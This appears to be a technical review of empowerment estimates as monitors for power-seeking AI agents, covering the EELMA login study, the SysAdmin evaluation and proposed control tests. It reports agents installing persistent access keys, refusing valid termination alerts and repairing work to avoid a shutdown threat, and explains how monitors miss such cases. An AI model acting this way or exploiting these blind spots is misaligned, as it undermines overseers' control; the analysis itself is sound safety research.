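Inflation creates a false rise in estimated empowerment when it grows between two estimates. A constant error, such as 0.5 bits, cancels when the earlier estimate is subtracted from the later one. Suppose an agent has four buttons that do nothing and a screen that shows one of 16 numbers at random. The plug-in estimate averages 0.03 bits from 1,000 presses and 0.88 bits from 40. An analyst who compared 1,000 presses before some event with the 40 presses after it would see an average rise of 0.85 bits, although the buttons did nothing throughout.

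Even when a difference in influence is real, the action before it may not have caused it. Suppose an operator gives the agent an administrator account in half of all sessions, and tells it to begin on the settings page only in those sessions. Opening that page then carries 1 bit of information about whether the agent can later edit the shop's prices, but doing so doesn't grant that ability.

Even if all the measurements are right, inferring an agent's motives from its influence requires a further argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law.

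Much of the formal case for expecting AI systems to seek power rests on theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They show, roughly, that a state offering more options gives an agent at least as much power under most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not the ones it might have had. He considers the reply that slightly different training could easily have produced other goals, but finds this reply hard to assess. His objection is strong against inferring a motive from one agent's estimate, but weaker against a general worry about systems whose goals nobody can choose precisely.

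Thorstad also shows how counting options can mislead. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. With 1,024 states, it has about 10 bits of one-step empowerment. If it moved there from the room with four live buttons, its empowerment would rise by about 8 bits, even though it had given up all its influence over the rest of the world.

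Song and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with high empowerment is not necessarily power-seeking, and they suggest using estimates for preliminary screening. But in a caption of the same paper, they conclude from a study of logins that effective empowerment can detect "pivotal power-seeking behaviors".

### The login study

In the usual WebArena setup, the agent is already logged in to the online shop's administration pages. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find a page with usernames and passwords and type them in before it could do any of its 182 tasks. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember one previous step. It failed in all 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

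The researchers then compared EELMA's estimates for entering valid and invalid details. The number of entries is in brackets.

| Field | Valid entries | Invalid entries | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 0.448 bits (458) | 0.170 bits (22) | 0.32 |
| Password | 0.210 bits (244) | −0.152 bits (265) | below 0.001 |
| Both | 0.365 bits (702) | −0.127 bits (287) | below 0.001 |

These 989 entries come from only 182 runs, so they are not independent. The researchers also averaged the entries within each run first, which gave 0.268 bits for valid entries and −0.094 for invalid ones. That difference was significant too, so the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

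Part of the gap comes from the mix of fields. Usernames make up 65% of the valid entries but 8% of the invalid ones, and they score higher than passwords whether the entries are valid or not. If the valid entries had the same mix as the invalid ones, their average score would be 0.23 bits, and the gap would shrink from 0.49 bits to 0.36.

The order of the scores is also odd. Song and colleagues argue that the password matters more than the username, because a valid username with a wrong password gains the agent nothing. Valid passwords should then score highest, but valid usernames score more than twice as much. Invalid usernames, which give the agent no access, score almost as much as valid passwords, although 22 cases are too few to be sure of that. The agent also entered a valid password 244 times but logged in during only 137 runs, so some of those entries must have been repeat logins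 or failed to log it in.

Other differences between valid and invalid entries could explain the result. A successful login opens a new page, whereas a failed one usually brings back the form with an error message. Similarly, in the text games, moves that changed the state of the game scored higher than illegal moves, which changed nothing. Song and colleagues do not compare logins with actions that open a new page without extending the agent's access, such as clicking on a product. A run in which the agent is stuck may also differ from one that is going well, because an error message on the current page suggests that the next page will show one too. The study is good evidence that EELMA can distinguish passwords that work from those that don't, but not that it measures how much access a password gives.

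The logins were not power-seeking by the definition in *SysAdmin* either, because the agent had to log in to do its task. Song and colleagues describe the page with the credentials as hidden, but the agent's system message, which they publish, includes the page's address. An agent that followed its instructions well would have found the page and logged in.

The estimates from the ordinary runs, where the login was automatic, also do not follow the level of access:

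| Model | Shop's customer pages | Shop's administration pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 bits | 0.36 bits |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 bits | 0.46 bits |
| o3 | 0.55 bits | 0.36 bits |

An administrator can change what every customer sees, but all three models had higher empowerment estimates when acting as customers. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ between the two parts of the site, but a monitor based on high average estimates would have ranked the customer sessions as more powerful.

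### Why a rare action scores high

The score for a single action compares what follows it with what usually follows from the same page, so it depends on how often the agent takes the action. Suppose the score is based only on the next page, the correct password always opens the administration panel, and any other entry leads to an error page. If the agent enters the correct password with probability p, that action scores log₂(1/p).

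| Share of attempts with the correct password | Score for the correct password | Score for a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.64 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 48% | 1.06 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits |

The panel gives the same access in every row, but an agent that nearly always logs in successfully gets its highest score for a typing mistake.

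In the login study, 48% of the password entries were valid, so this simple model predicts almost equal scores for valid and invalid passwords. Over longer delays, both scores would fall, because an agent that fails can try again and reach the panel later. The definition alone therefore doesn't explain the gap between 0.210 and −0.152 bits. Differences between the pages where the agent made the entries may explain part of it. Estimator error explains another part, since the true value can't be negative, so the average for invalid passwords is at least 0.15 bits too low.

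### A language model as the estimator

When Song and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate an agent's control from 0 to 10, the scores were 10 to 25 times the direct estimates in bits. In the prompt, 0 to 2 meant minimal influence and 3 to 4 meant weak influence. The paper doesn't describe converting the scores to bits before the comparison.

The ratio means little without a conversion between scores and bits. The direct estimate for Gridworld averages 0.134 bits, and 10 to 25 times that is 1.3 to 3.4. On the prompt's scale, those scores mean minimal or weak influence, which may be a fair description of an agent with 0.134 bits. A reader who took 3.4 as bits would conclude that the agent could choose among about ten different outcomes.

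The prompt also defined empowerment as a maximum over all policies, but the researchers compared the answers with effective empowerment, which involves no maximum. The prompt's example Gridworld state had four actions and three possible next states. If each action reliably leads to one of those states, the one-step capacity is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, about 12 times the average effective empowerment. A correct answer to the prompt would therefore have looked like a large overestimate. Comparing how the model and the direct method rank the states would be a fairer test, because a ranking doesn't depend on scale.

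### How many alarms would be right

Suppose 1% of an agent's runs involve power-seeking, and a detector flags 90% of those runs and 3% of the others. In 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 that involve power-seeking and 297 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of the 387 flags, or 23%, are correct.

| Detector and setting | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
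| Flags 90% of real cases and 3% of ordinary runs | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| Flags all real cases and 3% of ordinary runs | 100 | 297 | 25% |
| Flags 90% of real cases and 0.3% of ordinary runs | 90 | 30 | 75% |
| As in the first row, but only 0.1% of runs involve power-seeking | 9 | 300 | 3% |

When real cases of power-seeking are rare, reducing false alarms improves the reliability of flags far more than catching the last few real cases does. Inflated empowerment estimates add false alarms by pushing ordinary runs over the analyst's threshold.

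Repeating the flagged runs helps only if the false alarms are due to chance. If the detector's errors were independent the second time and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag 81 of the 90 real cases again but only about 9 of the 297 false ones, so 90% of the runs flagged twice would be real cases. But an interface that echoes commands, or a login that changes the page, has the same effect every time. If all 297 false alarms were flagged again, only 21% of the runs flagged twice would be real cases.

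### SysAdmin, an evaluation without empowerment

Azarm and colleagues looked for power-seeking directly in agents' actions. They had seven language models act as system administrators, each on an isolated Linux machine. Each run was a single conversation with ten tasks, such as setting up a server, and at most 25 turns per task. They chose tasks where seeking power might look useful but wasn't necessary. In one, the model had to configure remote logins, and also installing its own key for permanent access to the main account would count as power-seeking.

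The experiment had four conditions. The instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, a notice that someone would review its work for shortcuts, both, or neither. With ten runs per model and condition, there were 2,800 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether the record of each task, including the reasons the model gave for its commands, showed self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment or concealment.

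The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, or 1.82%. Two human reviewers examined all 51 and considered 11 of them benign, so 78% of the flags were right, compared with 23% in the example above. Power-seeking was about as rare in both cases, but this judge raised a false alarm on only 0.4% of the ordinary tasks. Early versions of the judge flagged too many tasks, so the researchers revised its instructions and told it to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice.

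The researchers corrected the rates with a standard formula:

corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of ordinary tasks that it does not flag. With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.996, the overall rate falls from 1.82% to 1.43%, or 40 of 2,800 tasks.

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
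|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the total, and much of its behaviour may have been due to confusion. The instructions listed the names of all ten tasks, and after finishing one, the model sometimes started another whose instructions it had not yet received. In one case it summarised some logs, then installed two programs and wrote a script for a data-processing job it had made up. Azarm and colleagues say its rate would have been lower if they had counted hallucination separately. The correction doesn't account for this, because it applies the same specificity to every model.

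Classification affects the results even more. During some runs, the researchers sent a security alert, with a valid code, telling the model to abandon its task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, saying they were attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs because it considered them unverified. The researchers' definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, but they put these refusals in a separate category. If they had counted the refusals as power-seeking, Opus would have had one of the highest rates instead of 1.03%. If its stated reasons were its real ones, however, it refused because it was mistaken about who was giving the order.

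The evidence for a stable disposition is also thin. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks without either addition, 7 with the threat alone, and 15 in each of the other two conditions, so the threat did not raise the overall rate. It did affect one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate was just under 70% and gave that as its reason. An empowerment estimate would probably miss this, because repairing an old task gives the agent hardly any new options. The judge could recognise self-preservation only because the model wrote down its reason.

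The sensitivity of 1 is the least certain part of the study. The reviewers found no missed cases in 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had not flagged, or in an unstated number of others, and assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were benign. At 95% confidence, that random sample is compatible with missed cases in up to 5.7% of unflagged tasks, which would mean 157 missed cases and a true rate of 7%.

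Azarm and colleagues also ran a control in which they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek extra privileges and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 runs, but the published average for the control is 9.3%, which would fit about one flagged task in each ten-task run. The control shows that the judge recognises open power-seeking that a prompt asked for, but it is weak evidence about subtler cases.

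### How a low estimate can hide a real case

Effective empowerment can miss power-seeking even when the estimator is accurate. It is the mutual information under the agent's own policy, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes is only a lower bound on the agent's empowerment. In the *SysAdmin* example, an agent that installs its own key but doesn't use it during the session then sees almost the same pages as it would have without the key. Its score for installing the key would be close to 0, although it could now return at any time.

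A strong disposition also lowers the score. An agent that takes over an administrator account in every session gets 0 bits for it, like the agent that always presses the same button. To show power-seeking, the analyst needs behaviour that recurs across tasks, but the score becomes less useful for detecting that behaviour as it recurs more reliably. Adding logs from other agents that behave differently on the same pages would raise the score again.

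Estimator errors can also hide power-seeking. EELMA's average estimate was 0.223 bits on the original Tower of Hanoi text and 0.025 bits on the rewritten version, although the agent made the same moves in both. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.1 bits would flag only the original.

Missed cases are also hard to find afterwards. Suppose such errors reduce the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 30% in the example with 10,000 runs. It would then miss 70 of the 100 real cases, but those 70 would be only 0.7% of the runs it did not flag. A reviewer who checked 51 unflagged runs at random would have a 69% chance of finding no missed cases.

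### Other uses of power measures in 2026

Few other projects in 2026 apply empowerment in bits to monitoring AI agents. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) regulates an agent's power but defines it as the set of tools available to the agent. *Active Inference* (2026) proposes using empowerment to describe how much agency an AI system has. It distinguishes what the environment allows, what the agent believes it can do, and what it can actually do. Its main hypothesis is that exploration raises empowerment, because an agent that understands its environment better has more control over it. If so, an estimate based on the agent's beliefs could rise after the agent reads a manual, even if its access has not changed. The method also requires an analyst to read the model's beliefs directly, which is not possible with a language model.

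Other researchers measure the power that people keep. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises channel capacity because it cannot be clearly interpreted as the ability to achieve goals, and proposes an objective for AI systems that accounts for people's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest monitoring a deployed system with their lower bound on goal revelation, which needs only two statistics from the system's logs.

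For example, suppose users achieve their goal in 80% of sessions and a random goal would come true in 10%. The lower bound is then 1.97 bits. If the success rate falls to 50%, the bound drops to 0.74 bits. This drop would be a reason to investigate, whatever the AI system's motives are. But a website outage or a run of harder requests could also cause it. And because the figure is only a lower bound, the users' actual influence may not have fallen.

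## Control experiments that expose a false reading

Before treating a high estimate as a sign of power, an analyst can make a change that has a predictable effect on the true value, then estimate again. Five checks of this kind cover most sources of inflation.

| Check | What the experimenter does | What should happen to a sound estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Swaps actions among visits to the same state | Falls to about 0 |
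| Inert actions and noise | Adds actions that do nothing, or random text in the outcomes | Stays the same |
| Random replay | Picks actions at random and carries them out in the real environment | Stays about the same |
| New seeds and wording | Repeats each action with new random numbers, and in other words | Stays about the same |
| Merging | Puts echoes and error messages into one category | Stays about the same |

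Shuffling, merging and adding random text need only the existing log. The other checks need new runs.

### Shuffling the actions

The experimenter shuffles the actions among visits to the same state, leaves the outcomes in place, and repeats the whole estimation. The shuffled actions didn't cause the outcomes they are now paired with, so any empowerment the estimator still measures is inflation. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, that score at least as high as the original. With 400 shuffles, it cannot fall below 1/401, or about 0.0025. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026), which looks for the effects of companies' actions in quarterly records, reported this minimum for every shuffling method in one comparison.

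The table shows the results of applying shuffling and random replay to five cases, using the plug-in estimator. Each case has 40 trials, in which every button or note occurs ten times, as does every door or room. Values are averages in bits.

| Case | True influence | Original log | Shuffled log | Random replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live buttons, outcome is the open door | 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 2 |
| Dead buttons, outcome is one of 1,024 random numbers | 0 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
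| Dead buttons, a timer opens the doors, and the agent presses the button whose lock it hears click | 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Agent with a hidden goal writes the goal room in a note it never reads | 0 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Same note, but the agent forgets its goal and relies on the note | 2 | 2 | 0.19 | 2 |

Shuffling exposes the false reading from the random numbers, because the estimate stays at 1.97 bits after shuffling. It does not expose the false readings from the timer or the unread note. Shuffling breaks every link between action and outcome, including one created by a hidden cause, so the unread note looks as influential as the live buttons.

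The shuffled estimates are 0.19 bits rather than 0 because some pairings recur by chance in 40 trials. Subtracting 0.19 from the live buttons' 2 bits would give too low a value, so the shuffled estimates serve only as a benchmark. The test can also miss real influence. If the log of the live buttons records both the door and a random number, the original estimate is 2 bits and the shuffled one averages 1.99, so 40 presses are too few to tell live buttons from dead ones.

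Shuffling can also expose a false rise in estimated empowerment. If a short log of buttons that have no effect scores higher than a long one, the shuffled versions of the two logs differ by about as much, so subtracting the shuffled scores removes the apparent gain.

With a neural estimator, the experimenter has to train a new network on each shuffled log. The network that memorised 40 dead presses, giving 97% probability to each remembered button, scores 1.96 bits on its own log but about −3 on a shuffled one, because three quarters of the remembered buttons are now wrong. This gap is not evidence of influence, since a new network could memorise the shuffled log just as well. The shuffled order must also stay fixed throughout training. If it changes at every step, the network cannot memorise anything, and the benchmark comes out too low.

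### Which actions to swap

Swapping actions only between visits to the same state matters when the action reveals the state. In the room with dead buttons and an unchanging picture, a network can wrongly estimate that the agent has influence because the agent's text names the picture. If the experimenter swaps actions only between visits with the same picture, the text still names the right picture and the false influence remains in the estimate, which exposes the error. Swapping across all visits breaks the match between text and picture, so the false influence disappears and the original estimate looks sound.

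Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, used a related test to measure how much game-playing agents relied on earlier screens. They replaced the actions with random draws from all the actions in the log, repeated this 100 times, and used the 95th percentile of the results as their threshold. Because the draws ignored the current screen, an agent that nearly always takes the same action on a given screen would be assigned much more varied actions than it chose. When data are sparse, this raises the threshold and can hide a real dependence on earlier screens.

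Steps within a session also depend on one another, so shifting actions by a short time leaves much of the real link in place. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, the detection score was 0.658 for the original data, where 0.5 is chance. Moving every action by one quarter left the score at 0.627 to 0.675, while moving them by four quarters lowered it to 0.517. For effective empowerment with an average delay of nine steps, the shift would have to be much longer than nine steps, but many web sessions last only about 20. Exchanging actions between sessions avoids this problem.

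Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied such tests to language models. Groups of ten agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, learning only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl measured coordination in the original logs and in copies with the agents' identities shuffled or each agent's guesses shifted in time. On one measure, only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Combining the p-values from all the groups still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, so the evidence must come from many moderately low values. This may show a weak general tendency toward coordination, but it doesn't identify any particular group as coordinated.

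### States that never repeat

If every web page in a log is unique, each group contains one visit, so every shuffle returns the original log and the p-value is 1, whatever the agent's influence. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) proved more generally that no valid test of whether two things are related, given a third, can detect much when the third almost never takes the same value twice.

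The control can swap actions among similar states, on the assumption that similar states lead to similar behaviour and outcomes. Kim and colleagues recommend a number of groups that grows roughly as n^(2/5), where n is the number of visits, which gives about 16 groups for 1,000 visits. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a follow-up also called *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, pair each visit with its closest match, which gives 500 groups. They prove that pairing loses at most a constant amount of power if the probabilities change smoothly from one state to the next. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (2017) instead gives each visit an action from one of its nearest neighbours.

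For web pages, the distance could come from a text encoder, but pages with similar text can differ in important ways. Suppose a group mixes pages where the agent is logged in with pages where it isn't. The agent opens the settings only when logged in, and the next page shows an account menu only when logged in. If each case occurs half the time, the action and the menu share 1 bit of information. Shuffling within the group removes that bit, so it looks as if the agent's action made the menu appear, when the login did. Larger logs make the problem worse because smaller differences within a group become detectable. Kim and colleagues therefore propose shuffling within fine groups while calculating the score over coarser ones.

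### Adding inert actions or random text

An inert action is one known to have no effect, such as pressing a button with no wires. The first inert action can add real influence, because with four live buttons, a button that leaves every door shut gives the agent a fifth outcome and raises capacity from 2 bits to log₂ 5 = 2.32. Further inert buttons should add nothing to capacity. But if empowerment is measured as mutual information with every action equally likely, adding 96 inert buttons to the four live ones lowers the value from 2 bits to 0.32, although the agent has lost no options. The simplest version of the test therefore compares inert actions only with one another, since the choice between two buttons that do nothing carries 0 bits under either measure.

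Adding commands that do nothing should not raise an empowerment estimate, so a rise reveals an error. If a game repeats whatever the agent types, going from four dead commands to eight raises the estimate from 2 bits to 3. Short logs also inflate the estimate as dead buttons are added. When each of 1,000 presses is followed by one of 16 random numbers, the average estimate rises from 0.03 bits with four dead buttons to 0.08 with eight.

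A notepad that nobody reads, including the agent, can also help detect a hidden goal. The agent may write its goal there, and if the estimator finds 2 bits of information between the notes and the final room, those bits cannot reflect the notes' influence on the room. The agent must choose its own notes, because randomly inserted ones would carry no information about the goal.

An experimenter can run the noise test on an existing log by adding random text to the recorded outcomes. Adding a random number from 1,024 possibilities to each outcome of 1,000 presses of dead buttons, which otherwise show nothing, raises the plug-in estimate from 0 to 1.42 bits. Doing the same to 40 presses of live buttons doesn't change the estimate, because it is already at its ceiling of 2 bits. The noise test therefore works best where the agent appears to have little influence.

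Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, trained one network to predict the next observation from the current one and another that also saw the action. The agent's extra reward was the difference between their errors, which was meant to separate what the action changes from what would happen anyway. Random text should raise both errors equally, so its effect should cancel, but only if both networks fall short of the best possible predictions by similar amounts, as the researchers assumed. A noise test could have checked this, but their experiments instead measured how quickly agents solved grid-world tasks. In one with three rooms, the agent needed 670,000 steps on average, compared with 6.7 million for an agent without the extra reward. This is good evidence that the reward helps exploration, but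 it doesn't show that the reward measures control.

The QR-code world of Levy and colleagues could serve as a harder noise test if someone disconnected the agent's controls.

### Random actions in the real environment

Random replay can distinguish two agents whose logs are identical. The experimenter returns the environment to a recorded state, carries out a randomly chosen action and records what follows. To estimate effective empowerment, the experimenter lets the agent take over again after that action. In the case of the unread note, the experimenter might write "kitchen" in a session whose goal is the bathroom. The agent still goes to the bathroom, and the estimate falls from 2 bits to the 0.19 bits that chance produces. An agent that relies on the note goes to the kitchen, and the estimate stays at 2 bits.

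Drawing the random actions from the agent's own frequencies in that state keeps the comparison fair. Otherwise an agent that always opens the same door would score 2 bits in the replay, although its effective empowerment is 0. Rare actions need extra trials. In Jung and colleagues' example, only one of 100 actions has a different effect, and 100 random draws miss that action 37% of the time. To avoid this, the experimenter can try each action equally often and then weight the results by the agent's frequencies.

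*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares its method with four others, three of which estimate the mutual information under the policy that produced the data. A hidden goal behind that policy's actions can therefore inflate those three estimates.

Rezende and colleagues describe an alternative that takes fewer resources, which gives more weight to actions that the agent was unlikely to take. Suppose the agent in the forest makes the sensible choice in 95% of encounters with bears and the opposite one in 5%. To imitate random choices, the method gives each sensible action a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 and each mistake a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. In 1,000 encounters, the roughly 50 mistakes carry half the total weight, and the log gives only about as much information as 190 random trials. The method also requires the probability of each action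 given what the agent saw, which is hard to calculate for a language-model agent.

Replay also requires an environment that can be reset. An experimenter can reset a copy of a website, but cannot take back an order from a real shop or make a customer forget a conversation. Without resets, one can replace a random 5% of the agent's actions with random ones during ordinary sessions. A thousand sessions of 20 steps would give 1,000 randomised steps, but they would be spread over many different pages.

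Random text is a poor source of actions because most strings produce only error messages. Random clicks are meaningful but can be unrepresentative. If each of 50 links on a page leads somewhere different, random clicking gives 5.6 bits, far more than the 0.36 to 0.71 bits that Song and colleagues estimated for the OpenAI models in WebArena. A better source is the agent's own actions on the same page in sessions with other goals. Using these actions carries out the shuffle in the real environment, so it requires safeguards against actions such as deleting data.

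### New seeds and new wording

To test for seeded randomness, the experimenter reruns each recorded step from the same starting point, with the same action and a new seed each time. In the text game where looking changes the die roll, running 100 trials with new seeds for each of the six possible numbers of looks lowers the estimate from 2.6 bits to about 0.03, which is sampling error. The estimate for the faulty lamp switch falls from 1 bit to the true value of 0.53.

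Random replay alone doesn't expose this error. If the environment restarts from the same seed, the number of looks still determines the die roll, even when that number is chosen at random. New seeds don't expose a hidden goal, because rerunning a session with its original goal and note leads to the same room again.

Rewording tests environments that a language model simulates. The experimenter varies the phrasing of an action without changing its meaning, then estimates the mutual information between phrasing and outcome. For eight ways of saying "open the drawer", it should be 0. If the phrasing determines the drawer's contents half the time, the estimate is still 0.78 bits after rerunning with new random seeds, and only the rewording test shows that this information comes from the phrasing. Rewording is less useful when a real person replies, since the tone of a message can influence a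 customer.

### Merging outcomes

Merging replies tests how much of an estimate depends on their wording. The experimenter estimates empowerment from the full text, then after deleting any copy of the agent's command, then with all error messages in one category, and finally from the state of the software alone. Suppose four commands each open a different door, four do nothing, and the game repeats whatever the agent types. If the agent uses all eight equally often, the full text gives an estimate of 3 bits. Without the echo, there are five outcomes and the estimate is 2 bits, so the echo added 1 bit.

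A drop after merging can come from sampling error as well as from an echo. For example, ignoring the 1,024 random numbers lowers the estimate for 40 dead presses to 0 by removing sampling error. Shuffling before merging distinguishes the two cases. The shuffled estimate is 1.97 bits for the random numbers but only 0.19 bits for an echo of four commands, because shuffling breaks the real association between command and echo.

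### Which check exposes which error

| Source of inflation | Shuffling | Inert actions or noise | Random replay | New seeds and wording | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short log, or a network that has memorised it | Yes | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
| Hidden goal or other confounder | No | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Luck counted as part of the action | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| False effect in a simulator or world model | No | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
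| Fixed random seed | No | Sometimes | No | Yes | No |
| Echoes and error messages | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Random replay needs enough trials, since 40 random presses reproduce the original log's 1.97 bits of inflation. It exposes a simulator's errors only if it runs outside the simulator. An inert action reveals a fixed seed only if it uses up a random number, as looking does in the text game.

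An experimenter can also combine the checks by replaying random actions in the real environment with new seeds, merging the outcomes by a rule chosen beforehand, and comparing the result with shuffled versions of the new log. An estimate that stays high has passed every check that applies to it, and if the estimate falls, running the checks separately shows why.

### What the EELMA paper tests

Song and colleagues report none of the five checks in full, although some of their tests come close.

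| Check | Closest test in the paper |
|---|---|
| Shuffling | Comparison with direct counts, and estimates from parts of the data |
| Inert actions and noise | Scores for legal and illegal game moves, and reworded observations |
| Random replay | Program-generated moves in the Tower of Hanoi, used only for the maximum |
| New seeds and wording | Three training runs with different seeds for the networks |
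| Merging | None |

Illegal moves have no effect, so they are natural controls, but the researchers compared them with legal moves. A stricter test would compare two illegal moves from the same position, where the true difference is 0. The three seeds varied the training of the networks but not the web sessions, so they don't test randomness in the environment. Rewording the observations tested whether the estimate holds up when the vocabulary changes, but not whether unrelated random text raises it.

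Shuffling would be the easiest check to add, because the code is public and the test needs no new sessions. Each agent needs its own shuffled benchmark, because an agent that writes many different actions gives the network more to memorise than one that repeats itself. Inflation could therefore change the ranking of models.

The main drawback of these controls is computing time. For the text games, training EELMA took about four hours on one graphics processor. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffles, or 76 hours of training, and 400 shuffles would take about 67 days. In WebArena, training added about 5% to the cost of collecting the sessions, so 19 shuffles would almost double the cost of the evaluation. Random replay would also require new sessions.
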